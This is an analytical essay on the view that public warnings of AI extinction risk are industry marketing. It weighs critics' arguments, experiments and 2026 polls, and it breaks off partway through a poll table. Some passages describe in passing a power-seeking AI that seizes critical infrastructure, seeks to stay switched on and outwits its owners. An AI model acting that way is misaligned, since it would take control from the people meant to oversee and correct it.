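# Why humanities-trained people often see AI risk as industry hype, and what the evidence shows

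## What the claim of hype says, and where it came from

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) have warned for years that it may be dangerous, and since 2023 the heads of several of them have said publicly that it could cause human extinction. Because sellers rarely talk this way about their products, many listeners conclude that the warnings are a sales pitch. They reason that a machine that might end the world must be very powerful, and that powerful machines attract customers and investors. Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings in particular can also advertise the technology's power.

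"Hype reading" here means the view that public warnings about catastrophic AI risk are mainly a way of promoting AI companies and their products. The word "mainly" matters because hardly anyone would deny that such warnings also bring publicity. People often link the hype reading with a humanities education, and its better-known proponents do include a linguist, a historian, a novelist and a media theorist. But some scientists hold it too, so the link needs evidence before anyone tries to explain it.

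A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) or Google DeepMind. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The review *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes the central scenario, in which a power-seeking AI takes control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole. Risk assessors normally multiply the size of a loss by its probability. This works badly for existential risk because the loss would be all of humanity and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at ten per cent is therefore offering a judgement, and much of the dispute about hype is over how far to trust such judgements.

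### The warnings, 2019 to 2026

Four episodes come up repeatedly in the argument.

- 2019: OpenAI said it would hold back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous for general release, and later released it, as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson recalls in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*.
- May 2023: The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, reproduced in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, that set extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
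- April 2026: Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found unknown security flaws in several operating systems, to a few vetted companies, in an episode that Olson treats as GPT-2 over again.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade above ten per cent, and politicians began calling for a slowdown.

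People began calling the extinction statement hype almost as soon as it came out. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who said the signatories were in effect shouting "hold me back!", like a man who wants the bar to think he can fight. Three years later the suspicion had become a standard question. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) describes a briefing, held by a Spanish press office for science, whose topics included whether the warnings were just a marketing campaign and whether financial interests lay behind the calls to slow down. The news outlet Zeteo commissioned two essays on Coxon's warning, one from an author who thinks the threat is real and one from the technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy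 the World*. The newsletter Big Technology complained that same month that only two opinions were reaching the public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that saying so is marketing.

### "Criti-hype"

Scholars were studying technological hype long before chatbots. The "sociology of expectations" examines how excitement about an invention draws in money and people, and clouds judgement. It has been an active field for over twenty years, according to a contributor to the website of 4S, a learned society for the social study of science. For AI specifically, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts Placani's narrower definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance".

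Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype", the favourite word of people who see AI risk as hype, in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He used it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted by Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel describes such critics as "taking press releases from startups and covering them with hellscapes", as quoted by the novelist Cory Doctorow in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*. Suppose a start-up announces that its software will do something astonishing. A critic who describes the terrible society that will result, without asking whether the software works, leaves readers alarmed and more convinced that it does.

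*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, gives an example from law. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated "emotion AI", software that supposedly reads people's feelings, as a tool of mass emotional manipulation. Campaigners had to redirect the drafting towards the harm such products were already doing. On this account, criti-hype can do harm even when the critic means well, because rules written for an imaginary product can fail to address the real one.

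Vinsel was accusing other critics of being credulous and choosing their topics badly. He was still criticizing them in 2024. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, which summarizes a later essay of his, describes his complaint that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology but then study whatever emerging gadget is in fashion, even though few people use it yet and it harms nobody.

Later writers applied the word "criti-hype" to different people. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* called the letter criti-hype because it took the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" from OpenAI's own paper. That is close to Vinsel's sense, in which critics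 repeat a company's boast, although the signatories included Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI. Doctorow, writing that November, still distinguished the "AI safety" crowd who made the marketing claim from the critics and reporters who accepted it. In September 2026 Seymour left out the critics and reporters and applied Vinsel's definition directly to an industry that says its own product could wipe out humanity. A month later Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defined criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

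The term's meaning changed along with its target. Vinsel used it for a mistake about evidence, which an honest critic could make, whereas Jones uses it for a motive. A reader who meets the term now may think a scholar of technology has established something about AI executives' motives, but the original definition doesn't mention them. Vinsel is himself impatient with AI alarm, and Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes him on two thinkers who "bloviate free of empirical inquiry". Both versions also assume that the claims are inflated. If a product does what its maker says, a critic who worries about it is not guilty of criti-hype, so the label can't itself show that anyone has exaggerated, and someone has to test the product first.

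### Five claims in one

Writers who hold the hype reading usually assert several things together. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, a column from September 2026, runs through exaggerated capability, cynical misdirection and the burying of "the actual problem" within a paragraph or two. Pulled apart, the hype reading contains five claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

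1. The speakers do not believe their own warnings.
2. The warnings bring commercial gain.
3. The speakers overstate what AI systems can do.
4. The danger is not real.
5. The talk draws attention away from harms that AI does today.

Claim 1 (insincerity) has fewer defenders than one might expect. The Indian Express columnist comes close to it by writing of the "malice" behind the 2023 pause letter. But Seymour says he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger, and Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has sold the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself. Proving that AI researchers are sincerely afraid would therefore not refute Seymour's version of the hype reading, because he already accepts that they are and his argument doesn't depend on their being insincere.

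Claim 2 (commercial gain) could mean that warnings happen to attract investors, or that somebody designed them to. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues the second in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He recalls that cigarette companies met in 1953 to plan their response to damaging research, and decided to call for more research. In his view, AI companies defend themselves differently, by flooding the discussion with possible future risks. *Big Technology* denies that warnings benefit the companies commercially, even by accident, because they invite pauses and hearings just when the developers need growth to justify their valuations. As marketing, it says, the warnings would be "a massive failure".

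On claim 3 (overstated capability), Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Of the five claims, this one goes out of date fastest. AI Snake Oil fairly complained in 2023 that GPT-4's results on exams designed for humans showed little about its usefulness at work, but judging the models of 2026 requires testing those models.

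Some critics infer claim 4 (no real danger) from claim 3, since a feeble machine could hardly take over the world. Seymour's main argument doesn't depend on claim 3. He says a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat has. Researchers may speak of its goals as shorthand for regularities in its output, but the extinction story depends on those goals being real causes that generate further goals, such as staying switched on. If he is right, even a very capable model would lack the goals the story requires. That would still leave open whether a system needs such goals to do great damage. Jones, who is just as scornful of the industry, calls the existential threat "very real", referring to rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure.

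Others flatly reject the danger. The retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer called the extinction claim "BS" in a tweet that appears in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), and Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American of AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". The academic literature partly supports these critics. Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found bold, often unsupported claims and much speculation about machine consciousness. They also hold that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. That is a reason to say the papers have not established the danger, which is a weaker statement than claim 4. Their search dates from September 2024, so the review does not cover anything AI systems have done since.

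Claim 5 (distraction) is about where attention and money go. Émile Torres, a historian of human extinction, objected in Salon that the people who signed the 2023 extinction statement would never sign one about the harms their companies were already causing. AI Snake Oil says that science-fiction worries have "sucked up the oxygen". Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. One real problem can crowd out another, and the public might have room for both worries even if the danger were imaginary. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit behind the statement, says in Popular Science that it is reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

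### What a motive can prove

People who see AI risk as hype argue mostly for claim 2, and readers often treat a good case for it as if it settled the other claims too. Logicians call this the genetic fallacy, which means judging a statement true or false by where it came from.

Suppose a roofer tells the owner of an old house that her rafters are rotten. He will earn a good sum if she believes him, but that doesn't show that he is lying. A man who spends his days among rotten rafters may well believe he sees rot everywhere. Nor does his gain show that the rafters are sound, which somebody would have to check by inspecting them.

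A roofer's financial interest in finding rot helps a homeowner judge how much to trust him. If he says "rot" at every house in the street, his saying it at hers is no evidence about her roof. She should then return to her estimate from before he rang, which might be one chance in three for a roof of that age, rather than drop it to zero. Similarly, a listener who completely discounts an AI executive's warning still has to weigh the other evidence, from outside researchers, tests and incidents.

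Some writers sympathetic to the hype reading accept that a warning can be right even if its source gives reason for suspicion. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces fears of AI to a small online community that has spent years obsessing over them, then adds that this "does not make them wrong", though it does call for scepticism. Big Technology notes that employees who resign in public can expect podcast appearances, book deals and lobbying jobs, but says this "doesn't invalidate the warnings".

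Accepting a claim because of its source is the same fallacy. Prospect complains that journalists in September 2026 took the researchers' figures on trust because the researchers were making the technology and were assumed to know best. Their jobs give them access to models that outsiders have not seen, but that does not mean they know what AI will do in ten years' time. Accepting the ten per cent figure because it came from inside Anthropic involves no more checking than rejecting it for that reason.

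## The case that talk of danger sells AI

A company's motive for warning about AI doesn't settle whether the warning is true. But critics have also described how fear of AI might make the companies money, and readers can compare those descriptions with psychological experiments, the companies' advertising and opinion surveys.

Most of these critics study language, media or society. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington who specializes in computational linguistics, so her work is more technical than the word "humanities" suggests. Hanna, a sociologist, directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Bender. Serazio chairs the communication department at Boston College. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe, and Marx hosts a technology criticism podcast.

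### From danger to price

Serazio's argument is the simplest. He argues that the most valuable companies in history must be selling the most powerful technology in history, or nobody could explain where all the capital is going. An executive who warns of extinction vouches for that power, and customers conclude that software able to wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails", as Serazio puts it. He thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone means them to.

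The argument's weak step is its inference from destructive power to usefulness. A virus could kill millions of people and have no commercial use. AI is unusual because the feared machine would be dangerous through its competence. It would plan, persuade and write software better than people do, and employers would pay for all of those abilities. Kayser-Bril points out that the nuclear industry never tried to advertise catastrophe and always played the risk down. He means this to show how strange the AI companies' behaviour is, but the difference has a simple explanation. The abilities that would let a machine outwit its owners would presumably also make it good at office work, whereas the risk of a meltdown does nothing to improve the electricity a reactor produces.

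The same reasoning applies to warnings about lesser dangers, such as job losses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, as Olson notes in The Straits Times. That forecast is alarming for graduates looking for work, but employers can read it as an estimate of how much they could save on wages. A warning that chatbots invent legal citations doesn't promise employers any savings. If Serazio is right, we should expect companies to talk more readily about AI doing its job too well than about AI doing it badly.

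Advertisements for AI mostly don't appeal to fear, which suggests that fear doesn't sell AI to the general public. Mother Jones' *How chatbot ads distort reality* (2026) describes a seven-part OpenAI campaign in which a young man cooks pasta for a date, another strains to do a pull-up and two teenagers try to fix their father's truck. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He explains that people won't adopt an unpopular technology until it seems to belong in their lives. That may well be right, but it means that companies use their paid advertising to reassure people.

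Some start-ups do use threatening ads. BetaKit's *Why "dystopian" ads are becoming a deliberate startup marketing strategy* describes a launch video by a small company called Orchid, in which one man warns another that Orchid's new AI agent is going to take his job. An earlier Orchid video, in which the agent saves a woman's anniversary after her boyfriend forgets it, drew 21 million viewers. Orchid's product is closer to an executive assistant, and its co-founder said the aim was to leave a lasting impression. A company that has raised two million dollars needs strangers to notice it, and provoking outrage is an inexpensive way to get attention, but OpenAI is already well known.

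The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks the larger companies are bad at selling. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), he imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a "Cursed Microwave" that cooks perfectly but leaves the whole family unable to work again and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would send the salesman away and call the FBI. There are some signs that the industry agrees with him. Early in 2026 Microsoft's AI division hired a marketing chief from Pinterest, and the chip-maker Nvidia appointed its first marketing chief. Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight* cited these appointments as evidence of an image problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already publicly accused Amodei of fearmongering.

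Smith's joke is a reason to doubt that fear attracts customers, because they have to live with the microwave. Fear could still attract investors, who only have to believe that other people will buy it.

### Fear of missing out

Bender and Hanna trace the link between awe and funding back to the Cold War. To get money from an American defence establishment that was trying to outdo the Soviets, the founders of the field made huge claims with little evidence. Marvin Minsky, who helped organize the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, described human beings as very complicated machines, which implied that simpler machines might replace them. He founded a laboratory and continued to receive Pentagon funds. By contrast, Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, was so shocked by how readily people credited it with a mind that he spent the rest of his life criticizing AI.

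In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their book, Bender and Hanna argue that the habit of comparing software with the brain now supports stock-market valuations. They say the comparison inspires awe, which attracts investors afraid of missing out. They cite Microsoft's plan in January 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and the second quarter of 2024, when venture capitalists put nearly half of their investment, $27.1 billion, into AI and machine learning.

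Even an investor who doubts the story can be moved by fear of missing out. Suppose she thinks a company has a one-in-twenty chance of building a machine that can do most office work. Her stake would grow a hundredfold if the company succeeded, and she would lose it all otherwise, so on average she gets back five times her money. A warning that the machine might be powerful enough to end the world makes the hundredfold return easier to imagine. The risk of extinction hardly deters her, because keeping her money in the bank wouldn't protect her from a machine that others funded.

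Bender and Hanna, though, are writing about comparisons with the brain. Other critics extend their point to danger. Marx holds that predictions of disaster impress potential investors. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* remarks that AI companies would not be the first to profit from predicting an apocalypse, since weapons manufacturers and cult leaders have done so before. We can't tell from the investment figures whether these critics are right. AI companies promised enormous profits and warned of enormous dangers in the same years, often in the same interviews, and investors might have been drawn by the promised profits alone.

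Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) describes a more specific mechanism. In the summer of 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned energy utilities about an AI attack on the electricity grid while pitching OpenAI's products to them. As with a burglar alarm, the customer has to believe that a particular threat is near and that the seller has the best defence against it. Olson sees the same approach in Anthropic's handling of Mythos, which came with a programme to help technology firms secure their software before release. This kind of sale doesn't involve extinction, and the threat could be real.

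In Jacobin, Seymour describes a way of raising money that works best if the speaker is sincere. He asks why people who see a ten per cent chance of extinction would keep building AI, and answers that the risk is their justification. They argue that if conscientious people don't build powerful AI with proper constraints, worse people will build it without those constraints. Such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to Google's DeepMind. On this reasoning, a greater danger makes it more urgent for the careful company to stay ahead, which costs more money every year. A donor or young engineer who accepts the premise has a moral reason to help.

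### Candour and forbidden fruit

Two findings from psychology are often cited in support of the critics. Olson cites one of them, saying that research going back to the 1940s shows speakers are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to an educated or sceptical audience. She says Altman has long understood this. In his twenties he spoke openly to a newspaper reporter about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product, and later he told the US Senate that AI could "go quite wrong".

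Carl Hovland and other psychologists employed by the US Army ran the best-known of those early studies. In 1945 they played soldiers a recorded talk arguing that the war against Japan would last at least two more years. Some heard only the reasons for expecting a long war, while others also heard the reasons for expecting a short one. Overall, the two versions changed about the same number of minds. But the two-sided version worked better on men who initially disagreed and on men who had finished high school, while the one-sided version worked better on the rest.

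How far Hovland's result applies to AI depends on what the company wants listeners to believe. The army speaker conceded points against his own conclusion. A company that wants people to conclude that its AI is powerful concedes nothing by saying "our AI might kill everyone", because that is a stronger version of the same claim. If the company wants people to conclude that it is trustworthy, the admission does count against it, so Hovland's result is relevant. Even then, he measured opinions about how long a war would last, which are very different from decisions to buy shares.

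Another problem for the hype reading is that candour is supposed to work best on educated sceptics, many of whom have heard the AI companies' candour and decided that it is a trick. It can't be working very well on them, perhaps because a concession stops working once people recognize it as a technique.

The second finding is that a warning can make something more appealing, which is known as the forbidden fruit effect. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published experiments on warning labels for violent television programmes. They asked people how much they wanted to watch programmes with and without warnings, and found that a warning from an authority such as the US Surgeon General tended to make people keener to watch. The usual explanation is reactance, the urge to do what someone seems to be telling you not to do. Gosselt and colleagues (2012) cite an overview in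 which high age ratings made programmes more attractive to children between 8 and 17, but may have put off younger ones.

Warnings on other products can make them less appealing. *Effect of health warning labels on motivation towards energy-dense snack foods* reports two experiments in which health warnings made people want the snacks less. *Warning labels on alcoholic beverage containers* reports a pilot trial among young adults in Mexico. Those who saw a beer with a yellow warning label were 44 per cent less likely to call it attractive than those who saw no warning. A red label had a weaker effect, which could have been chance, and neither label clearly changed how many people would consider buying the beer.

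Neither set of results fits an extinction warning well. Labels on violent films imply that people shouldn't watch them, and labels on beer warn of harm to the drinker. When Altman says that AI might end civilization, he isn't asking anyone to cancel a subscription, and cancelling one wouldn't make the subscriber noticeably safer. His warning therefore gives people little cause for reactance and little reason to avoid the product out of prudence. The forbidden-fruit effect is more plausible when a company actually withholds a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic with Mythos. Olson says that withholding GPT-2 mainly made people curious about what OpenAI was building.

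### Rules that suit the companies

Critics also think alarm helps AI companies politically, though they disagree about how. Some say it discourages governments from regulating them. The Indian Express columnist took the message of the 2023 pause letter to be that AI is immensely powerful, that only experts understand it, and that governments should therefore let the industry regulate itself. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Kayser-Bril similarly argues that by talking about the future, the companies made the present problems look small and presented themselves as the only people able to control their own creations.

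Others say that alarm leads governments to regulate AI on the companies' terms. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. The more frightening the technology sounds, the easier it is to defend expensive safety tests. Suppose a law requires every new model to pass tests that cost ten million dollars. A company with revenue of ten billion dollars can pay for them with 0.1 per cent of that revenue, but a start-up that has raised two million would have to close or sell itself to the large company.

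Both explanations are plausible, but they predict opposite behavior. Companies that raise alarm to win self-regulation should resist binding law, while companies seeking regulatory capture should ask for it, preferably in a form that is expensive to comply with. A company's aims could change from year to year, and two companies could have different aims in the same year. But a critic who counts both resistance to regulation and support for it as proof of the hype reading isn't testing that reading. To test it, the critic needs to say beforehand which laws a self-interested company would support, and then look at what the company lobbied for.

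Ben Green, of the University of Michigan's School of Information, would probably find much of this checking beside the point. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) argues that the trouble with hype is that it concentrates power and money in the AI industry, spreads AI quickly through other sectors and leaves the public without a say. He objects to the usual view that the problem is inaccuracy and the cure is better technical understanding. He recommends contesting the industry's legitimacy and organizing for different uses of the technology.

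A better benchmark score wouldn't refute this version of the critics' case, because even an accurate claim can concentrate power. But accuracy still matters to anyone deciding what to do. If some of the warnings are true, a successful campaign to discredit the people giving them could leave everyone worse off. Green also describes hype as stories that make AI seem transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. Warnings don't fit that description very well, because a researcher who calls for a halt is denying at least the last two.

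### The distraction hypothesis

Many critics care most about the last of the five claims in the hype reading, that talk of doom draws attention away from present harms, which researchers call the distraction hypothesis. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender list some of those harms: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. They say corporate laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios instead. Bender told the BBC, in remarks reproduced by Tech Policy Lab, that companies are in effect saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit labour. Marx also thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

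Many people outside the circle of AI critics have said similar things. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of the science journal *Nature* asked everyone to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. An arts and humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* explained why talk of doomsday might distract from present risks without anyone planning it. The scholar said that thought experiments about superintelligence make vivid stories, so they are easy to talk about, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

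The Contrarian makes a version of this case that is about blame. It calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass responsibility along until nobody holds it. The argument is that the more the public discusses what AI might decide to do on its own, the less it discusses what the makers of AI are deciding to do now. This could be true even if people worry about present harms as much as ever, because they might blame "AI" for those harms instead of a company.

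### What happens when people read about doom

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered the work, meaning they filed their hypotheses before collecting the data and could not choose them afterwards to suit the results.

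The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that a difference in tone wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in content.

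All participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the three studies, the questions covered how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate the immediate risks lower than people who have read nothing.

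The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, where a negative number would favour the distraction hypothesis. The last column gives the estimated probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05.

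| Study | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

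Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant. In that first study, reading about extinction made people more worried about immediate harms. A frightening story about AI may make all bad news about AI more believable.

The paper's title doesn't reflect the exception. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale, and the corrected p-value narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. Such a result is plausible, since a biased hiring program may well seem less serious when compared with extinction. But the third study, which was larger, repeated the test and found no drop. Its published figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect, so any drop among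 Americans is probably small. Half the participants in the second study were British, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't repeat the test in Britain.

Whatever they had read, participants considered AI more capable of causing the immediate harms than the existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they thought both kinds of harm would be about equally bad if they happened, which is strange if taken literally, since one of the outcomes is extinction. This suggests that many participants weren't treating extinction as a real possibility. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

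### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

The experiments are strong evidence against one form of the distraction hypothesis, in which reading about doom makes a person stop caring about bias and job losses. They don't test the form that Hanna and Bender mostly have in mind, which is about institutions. A person can easily hold two worries at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for six hearings has to drop one subject to take up another. An editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to make the same choice. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

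The method is also limited because Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about immediate harms, which brought those harms to mind. Distraction, if it occurs, means that people fail to think about these harms when nobody is asking. Participants read only five headlines in one sitting, which is very little compared with years of news coverage. And the three central questions measured worry, so they would not have picked up the shift of blame that The Contrarian describes.

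The evidence about institutions is thin. Kayser-Bril compared official documents from before and after 2023. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 don't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, a few seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

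The distraction hypothesis would predict that sequence. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, between the second document and the speech, and a sudden jump in what the public could see AI doing would also change what politicians said about it. Separating the two explanations would require measuring whether hearings, grants and press coverage on present harms fell as talk of extinction rose, or rose with it.

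The British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee behind that judgement also said that catastrophic risks were less likely but that nobody could rule them out. One committee can't represent all lawmakers, but this one had heard the warnings and still paid attention to both immediate issues and catastrophic risks.

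A poll suggests that people can believe in an AI catastrophe and still give it very little attention. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27 per cent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves only about 2 per cent who did both, so most of those who named AI seem to have had some other reason.

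Critics of the industry could cite these numbers. A public that thinks AI is powerful enough to end the world, but asks its politicians for nothing in particular, is close to ideal for companies selling AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, offers a simpler explanation, that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. The poll can't show which explanation is right. Because its questions treated AI as a single issue, it also can't show whether talk of extinction made people give present harms a lower priority. The fieldwork ended three months before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and either figure may have changed since.

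## Who thinks the warnings are marketing

In an online poll of 2,064 American adults, 26 per cent said AI leaders talk about human extinction as a form of marketing, to make AI products appear more powerful or important. About half said the leaders mean what they say, and roughly a quarter chose neither answer. The London firm Public First ran the poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the 26 per cent figure. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, so the true share of Americans who see the talk as marketing is probably between 24 and 28 per cent.

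The question covers only one part of the hype reading, the claim that the leaders are insincere. Seymour and Serazio don't rely on that claim, so readers who agree with them might have told Public First that the leaders meant what they said. The share of Americans who accept some form of the hype reading could therefore be well above 26 per cent.

The timing probably helped the leaders look sincere. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before, and on 12 September Amodei had published an essay asking the top American AI companies to slow down together. Landymore (2026) notes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Altman and Musk endorsed it. An executive who asks for limits on his own business sounds less like a salesman than one who only describes how powerful his product is. Public First might have got a different answer in 2023, or in a month without a resignation.

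Landymore calls the people who doubt the industry's sincerity "a loud minority". They slightly outnumber the people who see little danger. In the same poll, 22 per cent said there was a very small risk or none that AI would destroy humanity, while 26 per cent called the risk moderate, 20 per cent significant and 17 per cent almost certain. So at least 4 per cent of respondents called the warnings marketing without dismissing the danger, even if everyone who saw little or no danger also gave the marketing answer. The real share could be much larger, because some of those who saw little or no danger may have thought the leaders were honestly mistaken.

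Politics made a modest difference to how people rated the risk. The Express Tribune reports that 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, against 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) shows that 17 per cent of each group thought destruction almost certain, and similar shares chose "moderate". Most of the gap came from the answer "significant", chosen by 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters. The Blaze's figures add up to slightly higher totals, 72 and 61 per cent, but the gap is still about ten points. Neither outlet breaks down answers to the question about sincerity by party or education. The Blaze asked Politico for more details about the respondents but had received no answer by its deadline.

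### Distrust and fear together

Most people who distrust AI companies still worry about the dangers those companies warn about. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none.

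At least 47 per cent of Americans both distrust AI leaders and fear for human survival. Of the respondents, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival and only 26 per cent didn't express distrust. Even if everyone in that 26 per cent were concerned, the other 47 points would have to come from people who distrust the leaders. That is nearly two-thirds of everyone who distrusts them, and the true overlap is probably larger.

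These two views fit together. Someone who believes Altman is sincere when he says that AI might end civilization may trust him less for building it anyway. This distrust comes from taking the warning seriously, but a pollster who asks only about trust can't distinguish it from the suspicion that Altman is making the warning up. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Humans were the greater worry for 52 per cent, and AI agents for 33 per cent. Many Americans therefore see the people who control AI as part of its danger.

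Other pollsters found the same mixture that month. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. People who give that answer are criticizing the companies and accepting that the harm could happen, though "serious harm" includes many harms less severe than extinction. In the same poll, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

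An earlier CBS News poll asked about the companies' motives. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults (by coincidence, the same number as in the Politico poll) what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Respondents answered yes or no to four possible aims:

| Aim | Yes |
|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Replace human workers | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% |
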